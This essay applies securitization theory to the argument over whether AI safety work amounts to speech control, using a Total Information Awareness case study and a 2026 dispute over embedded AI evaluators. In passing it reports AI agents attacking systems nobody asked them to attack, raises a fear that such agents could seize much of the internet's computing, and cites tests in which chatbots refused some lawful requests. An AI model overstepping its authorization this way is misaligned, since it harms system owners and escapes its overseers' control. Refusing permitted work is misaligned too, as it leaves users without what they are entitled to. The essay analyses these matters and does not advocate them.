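# When AI Safety Is Heard as Speech Control, and What That Does to Trust in AI Governance

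## Securitization theory and the two meanings of AI safety

AI safety is the common name for efforts to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing harm, and it covers activities that have little to do with one another. A company will usually describe its chatbot's refusal to write a joke about an ethnic group as a safety feature. It will also describe bringing in biologists to find out whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon as safety testing. The refusal limits what the chatbot will write for people who could legally tell the joke themselves, at least in the United States, while the weapons test is meant to prevent mass deaths.

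People who want governments to regulate AI usually argue from safety, and some of their listeners hear a plan to control what people may say. A few definitions help separate the two meanings. *Content moderation* means the rules and practices that decide which expression a platform or an AI system carries, produces or refuses. At internet companies, the departments that moderate content and fight abuse such as fraud and harassment are called *trust and safety*, so "safety" was associated with speech well before chatbots became popular. *Catastrophic risk* means the risk of mass-casualty harm from AI, including weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of human control over the systems. *Speech control* means restriction of lawful expression by a government or a company. *Conflation* means treating content moderation and catastrophic-risk prevention as one thing, whether in a word, an institution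 or a rule.

The two meanings of AI safety overlap in places, which probably makes them easier to conflate. A model that refuses to explain how to make a virus spread faster is moderating content in the sense that it withholds text, but the refusal is meant to prevent a catastrophe.

Securitization theory is a framework for studying what happens when someone declares a threat to survival and asks for unusual powers to meet it. It comes from international relations, and its founders had European states and the Cold War in mind. It suits the argument over AI because many advocates of regulation make claims of this form, and because scholars have spent three decades studying why some of these claims persuade people while others fail or provoke resistance.

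### Security as a speech act

In the late 1980s, security scholars were debating whether their field should cover only military force or also poverty, migration and the environment. Baele and Thomson's textbook chapter *Securitization Theory* describes how Ole Wæver, then at a peace research institute in Copenhagen, joined that debate. Wæver worried that if scholars kept adding to the list of things that needed securing, it would come to include the whole social and political agenda, a worry some people now have about the word "safety". He thought the field lacked an account of how an issue comes to count as a security problem.

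Wæver drew on the philosopher J. L. Austin, who had pointed out that some sentences perform an action rather than describe one. A person who says "I do" at a wedding is getting married rather than describing a marriage. Austin called such an utterance a speech act. He distinguished the words from the act a speaker performs in saying them, such as warning or promising, and from the effect on listeners, such as fear or assent. In a 1995 chapter, *Securitization and Desecuritization*, Wæver argued that the word "security" works in the same way. When a representative of the state applies it to a development, they move that development into a special category and claim a right to use whatever means will block it. Much of the later debate within the theory is about the gap between the act and its effect on listeners.

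Barry Buzan, Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the full theory in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), the founding text of the Copenhagen School. A *securitizing actor*, who may be a politician, an agency or a pressure group, declares that something valued, the *referent object*, faces a threat to its existence. Historically the referent object was the state or the nation, but it can be a religion, an ecosystem or humanity. The actor asks for extraordinary measures, which break rules people would otherwise have to obey. An *audience* must accept the actor's claim "in order to legitimate the use of emergency measures" (Critical Legal Thinking, *Key Concept*, 2025).

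Until the audience accepts an issue as a security threat, there is only a *securitizing move*. *Securitisation and the function of functional actors*, an article on the supporting actors in securitization, quotes the 1998 book's condition that an issue is securitized "only if and when the audience accepts it as such". The same passage adds that acceptance need not result from free and equal discussion, since every political order rests on coercion as well as consent. But nobody can securitize by force alone, so the actor has to argue a case.

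Suppose the head of an AI laboratory tells a legislature that the next generation of models could let a small group kill millions of people, so the government should test every model before its release. The laboratory head is the securitizing actor, the nation or humanity is the referent object, and the testing is the unusual measure. The audience is harder to name. It might be the legislators in the room, the officials who would run the tests, other experts who could say the danger is overblown, or voters.

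Scholars use securitization theory to study how people come to share a perception of danger and what they permit as a result, not whether the threat is real. A securitizing move can rest on excellent evidence, so describing a warning about AI as a securitizing move is not a criticism of the warning. It does imply that the speaker has some responsibility for how the threat is defined. Balzacq (2011), in the edited volume *Securitization Theory*, points out that if threats were simply facts, the public could blame leaders only for failing to respond to them. If leaders also help to define threats, the public can hold them to account for the definition.

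### Context, persuasion and the four settings

In Wæver's early work, the speech act resembles a ceremony in which the right person changes a situation by saying the right words. Balzacq thinks this model is wrong, because a claim about danger has to persuade particular people at a particular moment, whereas a wedding vow takes effect by convention. Whether the claim persuades them depends on their memories and mood, and on the speaker's power and reputation. His example is Demosthenes, who wanted the Athenians to pay for fifty warships and a standing force against Philip of Macedon. Demosthenes spoke throughout of "us" and "our", and he reminded his listeners that they had beaten Sparta and granted that their fear of Philip was reasonable before he made his request.

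Balzacq draws two distinctions that matter for any attempt to regulate. The first is between *moral support*, which is the agreement of a broad public, and *formal support*, which is a decision, such as a parliamentary vote, that authorises the measure. Leaders want both, since a leader who wins the vote but loses the public may not stay credible for long. The second is between listeners in general and the "empowering audience", which has a direct connection with the issue and can let the actor proceed. The empowering audience for a law on AI testing is the legislature, but for a voluntary agreement between a government and a few laboratories it may be a handful of officials and executives, and the public may hear of the agreement only afterwards.

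Vuori (2025), in *Securitization as a context-changing speech act*, does not accept the turn towards context and defends the older reading. He argues that if circumstances explain why a claim succeeded, then nobody is responsible for having made it. He would rather study how the claim itself changes the rights and duties of the people involved, and keep that separate from the emotions it stirs up. Whichever reading one prefers, he seems right that a securitizing move alters the situation even when it fails, because later speakers and listeners remember it. An exaggerated warning therefore affects how the public hears the next one.

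Mark Salter's chapter on failed moves in Balzacq's volume offers the most useful refinement for AI. Salter replaces the single audience with four settings: popular (the general public and the press), elite (political leaders), technocratic (the bureaucracy, with its budgets and regulations), and scientific (experts). People in each setting have their own idea of what a good argument sounds like, so the same claim can succeed in one setting while failing in another.

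Salter's sharpest illustration is the Policy Analysis Market, a 2003 Pentagon research project in which participants would have traded on forecasts of political stability in the Middle East. Economists had some evidence that such markets predict better than individual experts, and the project did well inside the defence bureaucracy. To win funding, its designers had used dramatic examples, including the assassination of Yasser Arafat. The project lasted about a day after two senators and *The New York Times* made it public. Salter observes that the economists' talk of value-free, market-generated assessments, which had won over officials, became the main source of public criticism. Critics found betting on murder disgusting, and evidence of forecasting accuracy did not address that objection.

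Salter also thinks that a society can treat only so many problems as emergencies. Heart disease and road accidents kill far more Americans than the attacks of September 11, 2001 did, but nobody has managed to turn them into security issues. Political attention and public money are limited, and any threat comes to seem ordinary with time unless someone keeps working to prevent that. This problem is especially severe for advocates who warn of a catastrophe that has not yet happened.

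### Risk language and technical language

People can warn of danger without declaring an emergency. Olaf Corry's 2012 article on climate politics, *Securitisation and 'riskification'*, responds to the suggestion that risk has become "the new security", with governments making exceptional measures permanent and aiming them at dangers that are only potential. Corry instead treats risk language as a separate kind of speech act, which he calls riskification. An abstract by Gaan explains that people who speak of threats mean direct causes of harm, such as an enemy about to attack, while people who speak of risks mean the conditions that make harm possible and favour long-term precaution.

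Debates about AI include both threat language, such as "This model could wipe us out, so stop," and risk language, such as "Developers should document their tests and report incidents." Risk language involves much smaller demands at any one moment, but it may not be less alarming to someone worried about speech. Emergency powers at least raise the question of when the emergency will end, whereas precautionary rules have no natural end. Content moderation looks rather like this kind of risk management, since it goes on every day and deals mostly with harms that might happen.

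Danger can also be described in a way that hides the politics. Hansen and Nissenbaum (2009), in *Digital Disaster, Cyber Security, and the Copenhagen School*, use "technification" for presenting an issue as one that only expert knowledge can resolve, and hence as politically neutral or obviously desirable. They found it in computer security, alongside "hypersecuritization", their term for scenarios of sudden disaster cascading through a whole society, such as an "electronic Pearl Harbor". The combination can be powerful because a frightening scenario convinces people that something must be done, and the technical language suggests that specialists should decide what.

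Their case also shows that a claim can be judged a failure too early. In 1998 the Copenhagen School cited Pentagon warnings about hacking as an attempt at securitization that had not spread to other security issues. By 2009 Hansen and Nissenbaum could point to a presidential commission on critical infrastructure, a national cyberspace strategy, a prominent place for the subject in the Department of Homeland Security, and a NATO-backed cyber defence centre in Estonia.

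Technification matters when AI's two kinds of safety are conflated. Measuring whether a model gives useful help with a pathogen is largely a technical task, although deciding how much help is too much is not. Deciding which jokes a chatbot should refuse to tell is hardly technical. If the same team does both and reports both as safety results, the judgement about jokes can gain authority from the biology, and a listener who notices this may start to doubt the biology.

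### Countermoves, ordinary politics and justified emergencies

An audience can reject a threat claim by losing interest or by making a threat claim of its own. Stritzel and Chang (2015) call the second response *counter-securitization* and illustrate it with the war in Afghanistan. Stritzel (2021), in *(Re)reading Afghanistan through the Lens of Securitisation Theory*, describes it as a series of moves and countermoves. The American-backed government and its allies treated the Taliban as the danger. The Taliban presented the foreign troops as occupiers and the government as infidel and corrupt, and gained ground where villagers had lost confidence in the state's courts. When people stop regarding the speaker as legitimate, they look for another authority. Stritzel notes that a securitizing move meant to win permission for action may instead produce resistance.

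Counter-securitization means answering a threat claim by presenting the proposed remedy, or the people who propose it, as the real threat. This goes further than disputing the evidence, such as whether a model can really help make a weapon. Someone who says that the testing agency will end free speech has named a new referent object (free speech) and a new danger (the agency), and may then ask for unusual measures of their own, such as abolishing the agency. *Backlash* is the wider term for opposition that the safety claim itself provokes, as distinct from opposition that already existed.

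The theory's founders preferred *desecuritization*, which means moving an issue out of emergency language and back into ordinary political bargaining. The 1998 book called it the "optimal long range option", on the grounds that emergencies narrow democratic debate and tend to escalate conflicts. Research on health supports part of this concern. Baele and Thomson report Stefan Elbe's finding that describing HIV/AIDS as a security threat raised awareness and increased funding, but also favoured national responses over international ones and shifted the work towards military and intelligence bodies with the power to override patients' civil liberties.

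The preference for ordinary politics also has critics. Maria Julia Trombetta, in another chapter of Balzacq's volume, argues that warnings about environmental security led governments to adopt policies they probably would not have adopted otherwise, mostly through cooperation. She adds that insisting something is not a security issue can marginalize an urgent danger. This is an important objection for anyone who believes AI could soon cause mass casualties.

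Rita Floyd's "just securitization theory" of 2011 draws on the just war tradition to set three conditions that together make a securitization morally right. The threat must be objectively real and existential. The referent object, meaning the thing to be protected, must be morally legitimate, so a regime that abuses its people cannot invoke its own survival. The response must be appropriate to the threat. In the case of AI, few would deny that human life is worth protecting, so people disagree mainly about how real the danger is and whether a given measure fits it. A rule against offensive jokes, if defended only on grounds of catastrophic risk, would fail the third condition because it would do nothing about pathogens. A rule requiring tests for weapons knowledge might meet all three if the threat is real.

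However, Floyd's conditions concern what is right, and an audience may reject a just measure or welcome an unjust one. Studying consent requires a way to tell whether the audience gave it.

### The trouble with "acceptance"

The theory is weakest on how to tell whether an audience has accepted the argument. The 1998 book requires only that the argument about an existential threat gain enough "resonance" to make emergency measures possible. Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka (2016), in *'Securitization' revisited*, object that nobody knows how to observe resonance, and that without better criteria researchers cannot show that one explanation of a case is better than another. One proposal is to treat a change of policy as the sign of acceptance, but policies change by degrees, and there may be several audiences that disagree. In 2003 the British prime minister Tony Blair failed to persuade the public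 to support the invasion of Iraq but still won the vote in Parliament, so whether his move succeeded depends on whether the test is formal or moral support.

Scholars disagree about how to fix the concept of the audience. Wertman and Kaunert (2022), in *The Audience in Securitization Theory*, complain that lists of audiences can grow without end and never explain why one audience's consent is essential while another's isn't. They would count only the bodies whose approval the law requires, plus those whose approval the actor or the audience itself believes to be politically necessary. They report that Floyd would drop the audience altogether, calling it a "normative concept in analytical disguise" that scholars include because they think security policy ought to need consent. *Securitisation and the function of functional actors* keeps the audience but limits it to the people the speaker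 addresses, either to warn them or to promise them protection. On this view, librarians or civil-liberties groups who object on other people's behalf are "functional actors", who can endorse or contest a measure without being its audience. The article adds that governments often override even the people they promise to protect, as in the 2014–2015 Ebola epidemic, when many residents of the affected areas in West Africa strongly opposed the emergency measures.

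Balzacq admits that requiring visible assent creates problems, because some images of threat become common without anyone having agreed to them. Salter cites the REAL ID Act, which set national standards for American driver's licences, as a clear failure because the public and political leaders did not accept identity fraud as an existential threat. A few pages later he lists the same act among the notable successes, because it passed and drew little public protest. Both descriptions are defensible because "acceptance" can mean either agreeing that a threat is existential or letting a measure pass without much protest.

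The practical remedy is to break acceptance into parts. Salter does this with four questions of his own: whether people treat the issue as a political one, whether they accept the threat as existential, whether they accept the solution, and whether the actor obtains new powers. He treats success as a threshold that a claim approaches through all of these, instead of a simple yes or no. For AI, the question about political status adds little, since AI is already a subject of open political argument. The question about new powers, by contrast, runs together two things that people can judge separately: who gets the power, and what stops them from abusing it. A version better suited to AI asks:

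1. Did the audience accept the threat?
2. Did it accept the measure?
3. Did it accept the body that would wield the measure?
4. Did it accept the limits on that body's power?

These are *the four questions*. An investigator has to answer them separately for each relevant audience, and the evidence will vary: votes and statutes for a legislature, budgets and directives for a bureaucracy, surveys for the public. The investigator must still judge how much support is enough, and silence remains hard to interpret. But the questions make it possible to find that people believed in a danger but refused the remedy, or liked the remedy but distrusted the agency. A person who objects to AI safety as speech control may well accept the threat and answer no to one of the other three questions.

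### Total Information Awareness, 2002–2003

The Total Information Awareness (TIA) programme shows how the questions apply to a case unrelated to chatbots. In January 2002, four months after the September 11 attacks, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds experimental technology for the Pentagon, set up an Information Awareness Office. It was led by John Poindexter, a retired admiral known to the public from the Iran-Contra scandal of the 1980s, a secret scheme to sell arms to Iran and send money to rebels in Nicaragua. According to *Total Information Awareness Programs*, a March 2003 Congressional Research Service briefing for legislators, the office hoped to build a prototype within three to five years that would search large collections of financial, travel and communications data for patterns that might reveal a terrorist plot. Supporters expected it to give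 warning of attacks, while opponents expected the government to gain access to vast amounts of personal information and mistake innocent people for terrorists.

Most of the participants accepted the threat. Salter reports that even the librarians and civil libertarians who protested against the programme agreed that terrorism endangered the country. Ron Wyden, the Oregon Democrat who led the Senate opposition, said in a statement from his office, *Congress to Eliminate "Total Information Awareness"* (2003), that one could "fight terrorism vigorously without cannibalizing civil liberties". The remark shows that Wyden took terrorism seriously. It is weaker evidence that he thought it existential in the theory's strict sense, though whether he did made little difference to the outcome.

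Support for the measure differed by setting. The case was easy to make inside the Pentagon, and Donald Rumsfeld, the secretary of defence, approved the project. The scientific setting is less clear. Wertman and Kaunert, summarising Salter, list the project's review committee among its supporters, but Salter himself writes that Rumsfeld went ahead despite reservations from scientists and civil libertarians on that committee. In the popular setting, the idea did badly from the start. Newspapers reported that the system might collect people's card purchases, prescriptions, magazine subscriptions and e-mails. Library, privacy and libertarian groups campaigned against it, and the Senate voted in July 2003 to halt its funding. Salter classes this as an external failure, meaning that the audience understood the claim and accepted that the danger was real, but rejected the policy and the powers.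 Yet he classes the plan to search library records as an internal failure, because people thought reading habits lay entirely outside the state's security business. It is evidently hard to distinguish objections to a measure from objections to treating its subject as a security matter at all, especially when the measure concerns what people read.

Distrust of the body seems to have done separate damage, and TIA's name and conflicting budget figures did not help. IEEE Spectrum's *TIA Is Dead--Long Live TIA* called the name Orwellian, and the Pentagon had already changed "Total" to "Terrorism" to try to soften it. A senior defence official told the press that TIA would cost $10 million in the 2003 fiscal year, while the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaigning group, put the cost at $112 million. The Congressional Research Service explained that the official was counting only the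 work of joining the parts together, and that the office's sixteen research efforts came to $137.5 million. The $10 million figure was accurate for that work alone, but it can't have reassured anyone who later saw a higher one.

The Policy Analysis Market, a betting project from the same office as Terrorism Information Awareness (TIA), came next. Wyden told Government Executive, in *Congress funds Defense, kills Terrorism Information Awareness* (2003), that discovering the project gave him "additional incentive" to end TIA. The project was evidence about the judgement of the people who would search the data, not about whether such searches find terrorists.

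Officials tried to address the worry about who would control the tool. In March 2003 Paul McHale, an assistant secretary of defence, told Congress that the Pentagon did not expect to use the finished system itself. He said civilian law enforcement would operate it, subject to oversight by judges and Congress. This proposal covered both who would run the system and what limits they would face, but nobody had yet written down the future arrangement.

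Congress had meanwhile begun by limiting the programme. Wyden's amendment to the 2003 budget required the secretary of defence, the attorney general and the director of central intelligence to deliver a detailed report on it by May 20, or the programme would lose its funding. Work continued in the meantime, so for some months Congress was in effect giving conditional consent. It withdrew that consent in September. The Congressional Record's *Conference Report on H.R. 2658* (2003) contains the final terms. Congress barred spending on TIA or any successor and ordered the closure of Poindexter's office "immediately". Yet it let DARPA keep four of the office's other projects, including war-gaming and translation software, which suggests that members objected to the office as well as to its main product.

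The same law made an exception that let intelligence agencies keep developing "processing, analysis, and collaboration tools" for counterterrorism, with details and funding in a classified annex. Its public text allowed them to deploy the tools only in lawful military operations outside the United States, or in lawful foreign intelligence work conducted wholly overseas or wholly against people who were not American citizens. So Congress refused the measure for use on Americans but accepted something close to it for use on others, with the activities kept secret.

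*NSA Warrantless Wiretapping and Total Information Awareness* (Schneier, 2006) cites a *National Journal* report from that year that two main components of TIA had moved to a research unit at the headquarters of the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications. The core architecture for joining the tools together had been renamed Basketball, and a system for helping analysts anticipate attacks had become Topsail. Wyden questioned intelligence chiefs about the transfers at a Senate hearing that Democracy Now! covered. The 2003 exception may have fully permitted the transfers. Still, TIA was a failed move only in the popular setting and on the Senate floor. In the technocratic setting, where officials had accepted the measure from the beginning, a good part of it survived under other names.

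## The case that AI safety is a route to speech control

People who hear speech control in AI safety worry that a small group will decide what AI may say in answer to everyone's questions. Opponents of Total Information Awareness had a related worry, that officials would read their records. Two camps see AI safety this way. The political camp is mostly American technology investors and conservative campaigners, who believe that progressives used "safety" to silence them on social media and are about to do it again through AI. The civil-libertarian camp objects to restrictions on lawful expression whichever party benefits.

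### Andreessen's essay and "Preemptive Safetyism"

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist and longtime Facebook board member, made the best-known early statement of the political version of this case in his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He called the idea that AI would decide to kill everyone a category error, arguing that software doesn't want anything. He then addressed the fear that AI would damage society by producing hate speech and misinformation. In his account, "AI safety" was at first the term of people worried about extinction, and the field switched to "AI alignment" as people worried about social harms took it over. Alignment means the effort to make AI act on human values, and Andreessen asked whose values those would be.

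He answered with the example of social media. He granted that every platform needs some limits, and that nearly every society forbids child sexual abuse material and incitement to violence. But he argued that once a company has a system for removing the worst material, government agencies and pressure groups ask it to remove more, and he didn't expect them ever to stop. He expected the same with AI, with higher stakes, because he thought AI would become "the control layer for everything in the world".

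Andreessen also had a theory of motives, borrowed from the economics of Prohibition. "Baptists" sincerely believe that a product is dangerous, while "bootleggers" make money when the law restricts it. Sincere safety advocates supply the moral case, and the largest AI companies get rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. (Andreessen invests in AI companies, so he has a financial interest of his own.)

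Jacob Mchangama, a Danish lawyer who founded the think tank The Future of Free Speech, arrives at a similar worry from the history of censorship. He has written about "elite panic", established authorities' fear of each new means of communication, from the printing press onwards. He calls the AI version "Preemptive Safetyism", in which governments and companies restrict models' output because somebody has predicted a harm, before anyone has shown that the harm occurs or that the restriction would prevent it. In 2024 he and a colleague, Jordi Calvet-Bademunt, gave leading chatbots lawful but contentious requests. Under limits the companies had set themselves, all the chatbots refused to write posts opposing the participation of transgender women in women's sports, although most of them wrote posts in favour.

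The political version of the argument holds only if a faction wants to control opinion and is gaining the means to do so. The civil-libertarian version requires only vague rules and cautious companies, so it would still hold if every safety researcher were proven politically neutral. It also applies to a conservative government that presses companies to make their chatbots less "woke". It is weakest as an argument against precautionary restrictions. Waiting for evidence of harm makes sense for misinformation, because other people can answer a false claim and the damage is usually limited. Waiting makes much less sense for instructions on spreading a virus, because the evidence might be an epidemic.

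### The dispute over embedded evaluators

In September 2026 the political version gained a specific target. Early that month Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, with safety warnings that caused a stir in Washington. On September 12 Anthropic's chief executive argued for slowing the development of AI in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He thought a slowdown had made little sense in 2023, but gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and in the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. The incident did little damage, but Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group with the same faults could take over much of the internet's computing equipment.

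Amodei proposed three steps: outside evaluators inside each leading company, common standards and limits on speed among companies in democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments. The evaluators would have ongoing access much like an employee's. They would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both finished models and how the company trains them. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks, and he named METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do on their own, as a suitable organisation. Anthropic immediately committed to this step and called on governments to require it of competitors. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) notes his concession that, although Anthropic's safety reports run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing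 what to include and omit".

David Sacks answered within a day. Sacks, an investor and co-host of the *All-In* podcast, had been the White House's AI and crypto "czar" until March and remained an adviser to President Trump. His first objections were mainly economic. He told the companies to slow down by themselves if they wished, but without suspending antitrust law "so you can form a cartel" or replacing product liability with a government approval process (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He also questioned METR's independence. Over the next few days he told CBS News that "this is becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026) and suggested that Coxon's resignation was "orchestrated" (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*).

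On September 18 the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of testing organisations, published an open letter on how such evaluators should work. Transluce, a nonprofit research group, founded the Forum and chairs it. In the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), the signatories asked every leading AI company to accept five conditions:

1. The evaluators are independent. No AI company owns them, does other significant business with them, or makes payment depend on what they find.
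2. Each company takes in several evaluation organisations with different expertise, and lets them say where they disagree.
3. Evaluators can publish their methods and findings, after a time-limited process for removing sensitive material, and can speak directly to the company's board.
4. The company does not retaliate over unflattering conclusions, and funding arrangements give evaluators confidence that they will keep their money.
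5. Evaluators get the same access as the senior employees who do comparable risk assessments.

More than 100 people signed at first, and Transluce's *Governance* page later put the number above 200.

Sacks (2026) responded the same day in *This is Trust & Safety 2.0*, arguing that during earlier "media-generated panics" over Russian interference and Covid, social media companies had created trust and safety teams "to censor conservative and dissident voices". In his account, those teams worked with left-wing pressure groups to get around the First Amendment until Elon Musk bought Twitter and exposed them. He wrote that the plan now was to place "unfireable EA minders inside every AI company". EA stands for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has put a lot of money into AI safety. Sacks expected the new censorship to be more comprehensive and more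 subtle than the old, and he expected the evaluators to tell the press that a company was endangering humanity whenever they failed to get their way.

Parts of this description match the letter. The third condition would let evaluators take a complaint to the public, and the fourth would make them hard to remove. The signatories did not say who would dismiss an incompetent or biased evaluator, so "unaccountable" is also a reasonable criticism. However, they asked for access and the right to publish, not for power to block a model's release or change its answers. Sacks's own example also fits his argument poorly. Karpf (2026) reported in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Musk had responded favourably to Amodei's proposal, and the Forum's letter cites a post by Musk among the company leaders' calls for embedded evaluators.

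Three days later the Foundation for Freedom Online, a campaigning group that investigates what it calls the censorship industry, set out the charge at length in *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026). It described a self-reinforcing system in which AI companies commission evaluations, safety organisations publicise alarming incidents, and donors subsidise journalists to cover them. On this account, the resulting fear increases demand for evaluators, so the people who define the danger also become its official judges.

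Safety advocates had answered a version of this charge in 2025, when Sacks and his co-hosts blamed effective altruists for chatbots with progressive politics. The advocates replied that the people who want to adjust a chatbot's politics and the people who fear losing control of AI are different people. In September 2026, critics of the administration called its attacks on effective altruism a distraction from growing public concern about AI, according to *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026). Neither reply deals much with how to restrain a bad evaluator. The Forum's more practical answer is AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations that it published in December 2025 and recommends in its letter.

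Other critics disliked the proposal for reasons unrelated to speech. Karpf asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all, given that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raised the question of how to ensure that evaluators' access produces useful results. The idea still had supporters. By October, according to Johnson's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), California and dozens of countries wanted mandatory AI audits. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed principles for legislation, and Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) lists embedded evaluators third among them.

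### The argument, premise by premise

Without the personal attacks, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. "Safety" has no fixed limit, so whoever defines it decides what may be said.
2. Safety teams at social media platforms suppressed lawful dissent.
3. The same people and institutions are moving into AI safety.
4. AI systems now answer questions for more than a billion people.
5. Power over AI models is therefore power over speech.

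The claims about platforms, personnel and the number of users are factual, so evidence can in principle settle them. The claim about the word "safety" is partly about meaning and partly a prediction of how institutions behave. The last line is an inference that someone could reject while accepting everything above it.

The Forum's letter gives the claim about "safety" some support. The signatories want evaluators to cover "a range of priority risk areas", without specifying which. They cite as early adopters of AEF-1 a METR report on the risks of advanced models, the biosecurity group SecureBio, and a Transluce evaluation concerned with mental health. How a chatbot should talk to a distressed person is a serious question, but it concerns what the chatbot says. The same standard therefore covers both catastrophic risk and something close to content moderation, and critics complain about this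 sort of conflation.

The best objection is that a law can define "safety" narrowly even if people use the word loosely. Food safety inspectors work from a list of hazards, and a statute or contract could likewise confine AI evaluators to weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The premise also moves too quickly from defining what is unsafe to deciding what is allowed, since an evaluator's opinion that an answer is unsafe restricts nothing unless the company or the government acts on it. So the premise describes the current use of the word fairly well, but it doesn't show that the word will always be used so loosely.

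It is up to historians and courts to determine how far platform teams suppressed lawful dissent and how far governments made them do it. Defenders of those teams say that companies were applying their own rules and that much of the work concerned fraud and abuse. Even if Sacks's account is right, it shows that a safety department can be misused, not that AI evaluators will misuse theirs.

The political version of the case rests mainly on a claim about personnel, for which the Foundation's evidence is uneven. Its main example of someone who moved from governing platforms to governing AI is Aviv Ovadya. In 2021 Ovadya sent Facebook's Oversight Board a set of alternatives for Donald Trump's account, including a seven-day delay on posts, limits on their frequency, and comprehension questions for readers who wanted to see posts that broke the rules. In 2023 OpenAI named Ovadya to a committee advising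 on ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in public participation in AI rules. Ovadya did therefore move from one field to the other, and the AI work also concerned speech, since the rules included how chatbots should treat public figures and disputed views.

The Foundation calls the 2021 submission lobbying for censorship. Facebook had already suspended Trump when Ovadya wrote it, so most of the options would have let Trump say more than the ban did. They would also have restricted him more than restoring his account, and a free-speech advocate could reasonably find the comprehension questions worse than patronising. But a seat on a grants committee is different from a job evaluating models for dangerous abilities. The evidence for the further link to the National Endowment for Democracy, which Congress funds, is weak because it consists largely of an article that Ovadya published in the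 Endowment's journal.

The claims about METR are weaker as evidence of speech control. The Foundation calls METR Anthropic's favoured evaluator, which is fair because Amodei named no other organisation for the role. It objects that METR works with RAND, a research organisation that gets more than half of its funding from the federal government. RAND has worked mainly for federal agencies since its early years as an air force project. But Trump ran the federal government in September 2026, so the funding is poor evidence of a plot against conservatives. The Foundation also objects that METR's chief executive has argued for open borders. That opinion does not obviously affect whether METR can measure a model's skill at hacking, though it may well affect whether conservatives trust the measurement.

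Joe Bak-Coleman, a critic with the opposite fear, offers better evidence of a closed circle. He has published research on curbing viral misinformation and regards predictions that AI will destroy humanity as crank claims. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), he found that most of the Forum's twelve member organisations belong to a network that grew with effective-altruist funding. The same people recur on their boards and staffs. Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, had been a founding adviser at Transluce. Page Hedley, who runs the standards group Guidelight, had worked for OpenAI and for an effective-altruist funder. Five days later, in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), Bak-Coleman listed gaps in AEF-1. The standard's employment check misses recent jobs at AI companies and pending offers from them, and its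 donors may hold undisclosed stakes in those companies.

Sacks is therefore right that one movement's money and people are prominent among the evaluators. But he concludes that the evaluators will bully the companies, while Bak-Coleman concludes that they will be too kind to them. Shared funding and friendships are consistent with either prediction. The wider group of signatories is also varied. It includes Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist known for scepticism about AI doom, and Joy Buolamwini, who campaigns against bias in AI. It also includes Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI, and a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency. Those last two are unlikely to reassure anyone who already suspects a link between safety groups and the state.

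AI systems do answer questions for more than a billion people. The objection is that this reach alone doesn't give anyone control, because users can switch to another chatbot, run a downloadable model on their own computer, or look the matter up elsewhere. A social media company silences a speaker when it deletes a post, but a user whose request a chatbot refuses can still write the text without it. Choice protects users less if every leading company takes advice from the same few evaluators, so the Forum's condition about several organisations with differing views matters. That condition would do more good if the organisations shared fewer donors and board members.

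Whether power over models gives someone power over speech depends on the kind of power. A body that can forbid a model's release until its answers are acceptable plainly has power over speech. An evaluator who can only read and publish has much less, but still has some, because companies dislike bad publicity. A firm that expects a critical report on its model's political answers may train the model to avoid politics. Users would then never see the answers the model would otherwise have given, even though no one had ordered the change. This is the strongest reading of Sacks's word "subtle", and it connects the political version of the case to Mchangama's, since both describe companies that restrict more than any law requires.

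However, much of what evaluators examine is conduct. An agent that breaks into another company's servers isn't expressing a view, and a report about the break-in gives the agent's developer no reason to change what it says about immigration. The inference therefore holds for evaluators who grade lawful answers, or are free to start doing so, but mostly fails for those confined to weapons and cyberattacks. Evidence that companies changed their models' answers on lawful political subjects after pressure from an embedded evaluator would strengthen the inference.

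### Free speech as the thing under threat

In securitization theory, Amodei made a securitizing move and Sacks answered it with counter-securitization. For Amodei, the referent object, or the thing to be protected, is society at large. The threat is AI that escapes control, and the unusual measure is to let outsiders monitor a private company from within. Sacks doubted that danger and also named free speech as the thing that needs protection and the evaluators as the threat to it. He cited past emergencies as evidence, saying that each earlier panic had served as an excuse for censorship.

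The four questions show where Sacks disagreed with Amodei. He spoke of panic about the threat, though he does not think AI is harmless. He rejected the measure and was most emphatic about the body and its limits: "These groups haven't earned our trust, and their agenda is not our safety." On its own, that sentence suggests a more trustworthy evaluator might satisfy him.

His warning in November makes this doubtful. After the midterm elections, Sacks discussed AI policy and the new Congress at the TomorrowX Summit in Austin. The conservative blogger Sundance (2026) posted the recording and its description in *The Federal Dept of AI?*. Sacks argued that a federal Department of AI with the power to approve every model would slow the country down and allow government pressure on what AI can say. Sundance went further and predicted a "comprehensive takeover of all information". Sacks also said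 that the future that worried him most was an "AI overlord", so he too sees a danger in powerful AI. But he had now objected to private evaluators because they answer to nobody and to a public agency because it answers to politicians, which leaves few bodies he could accept.

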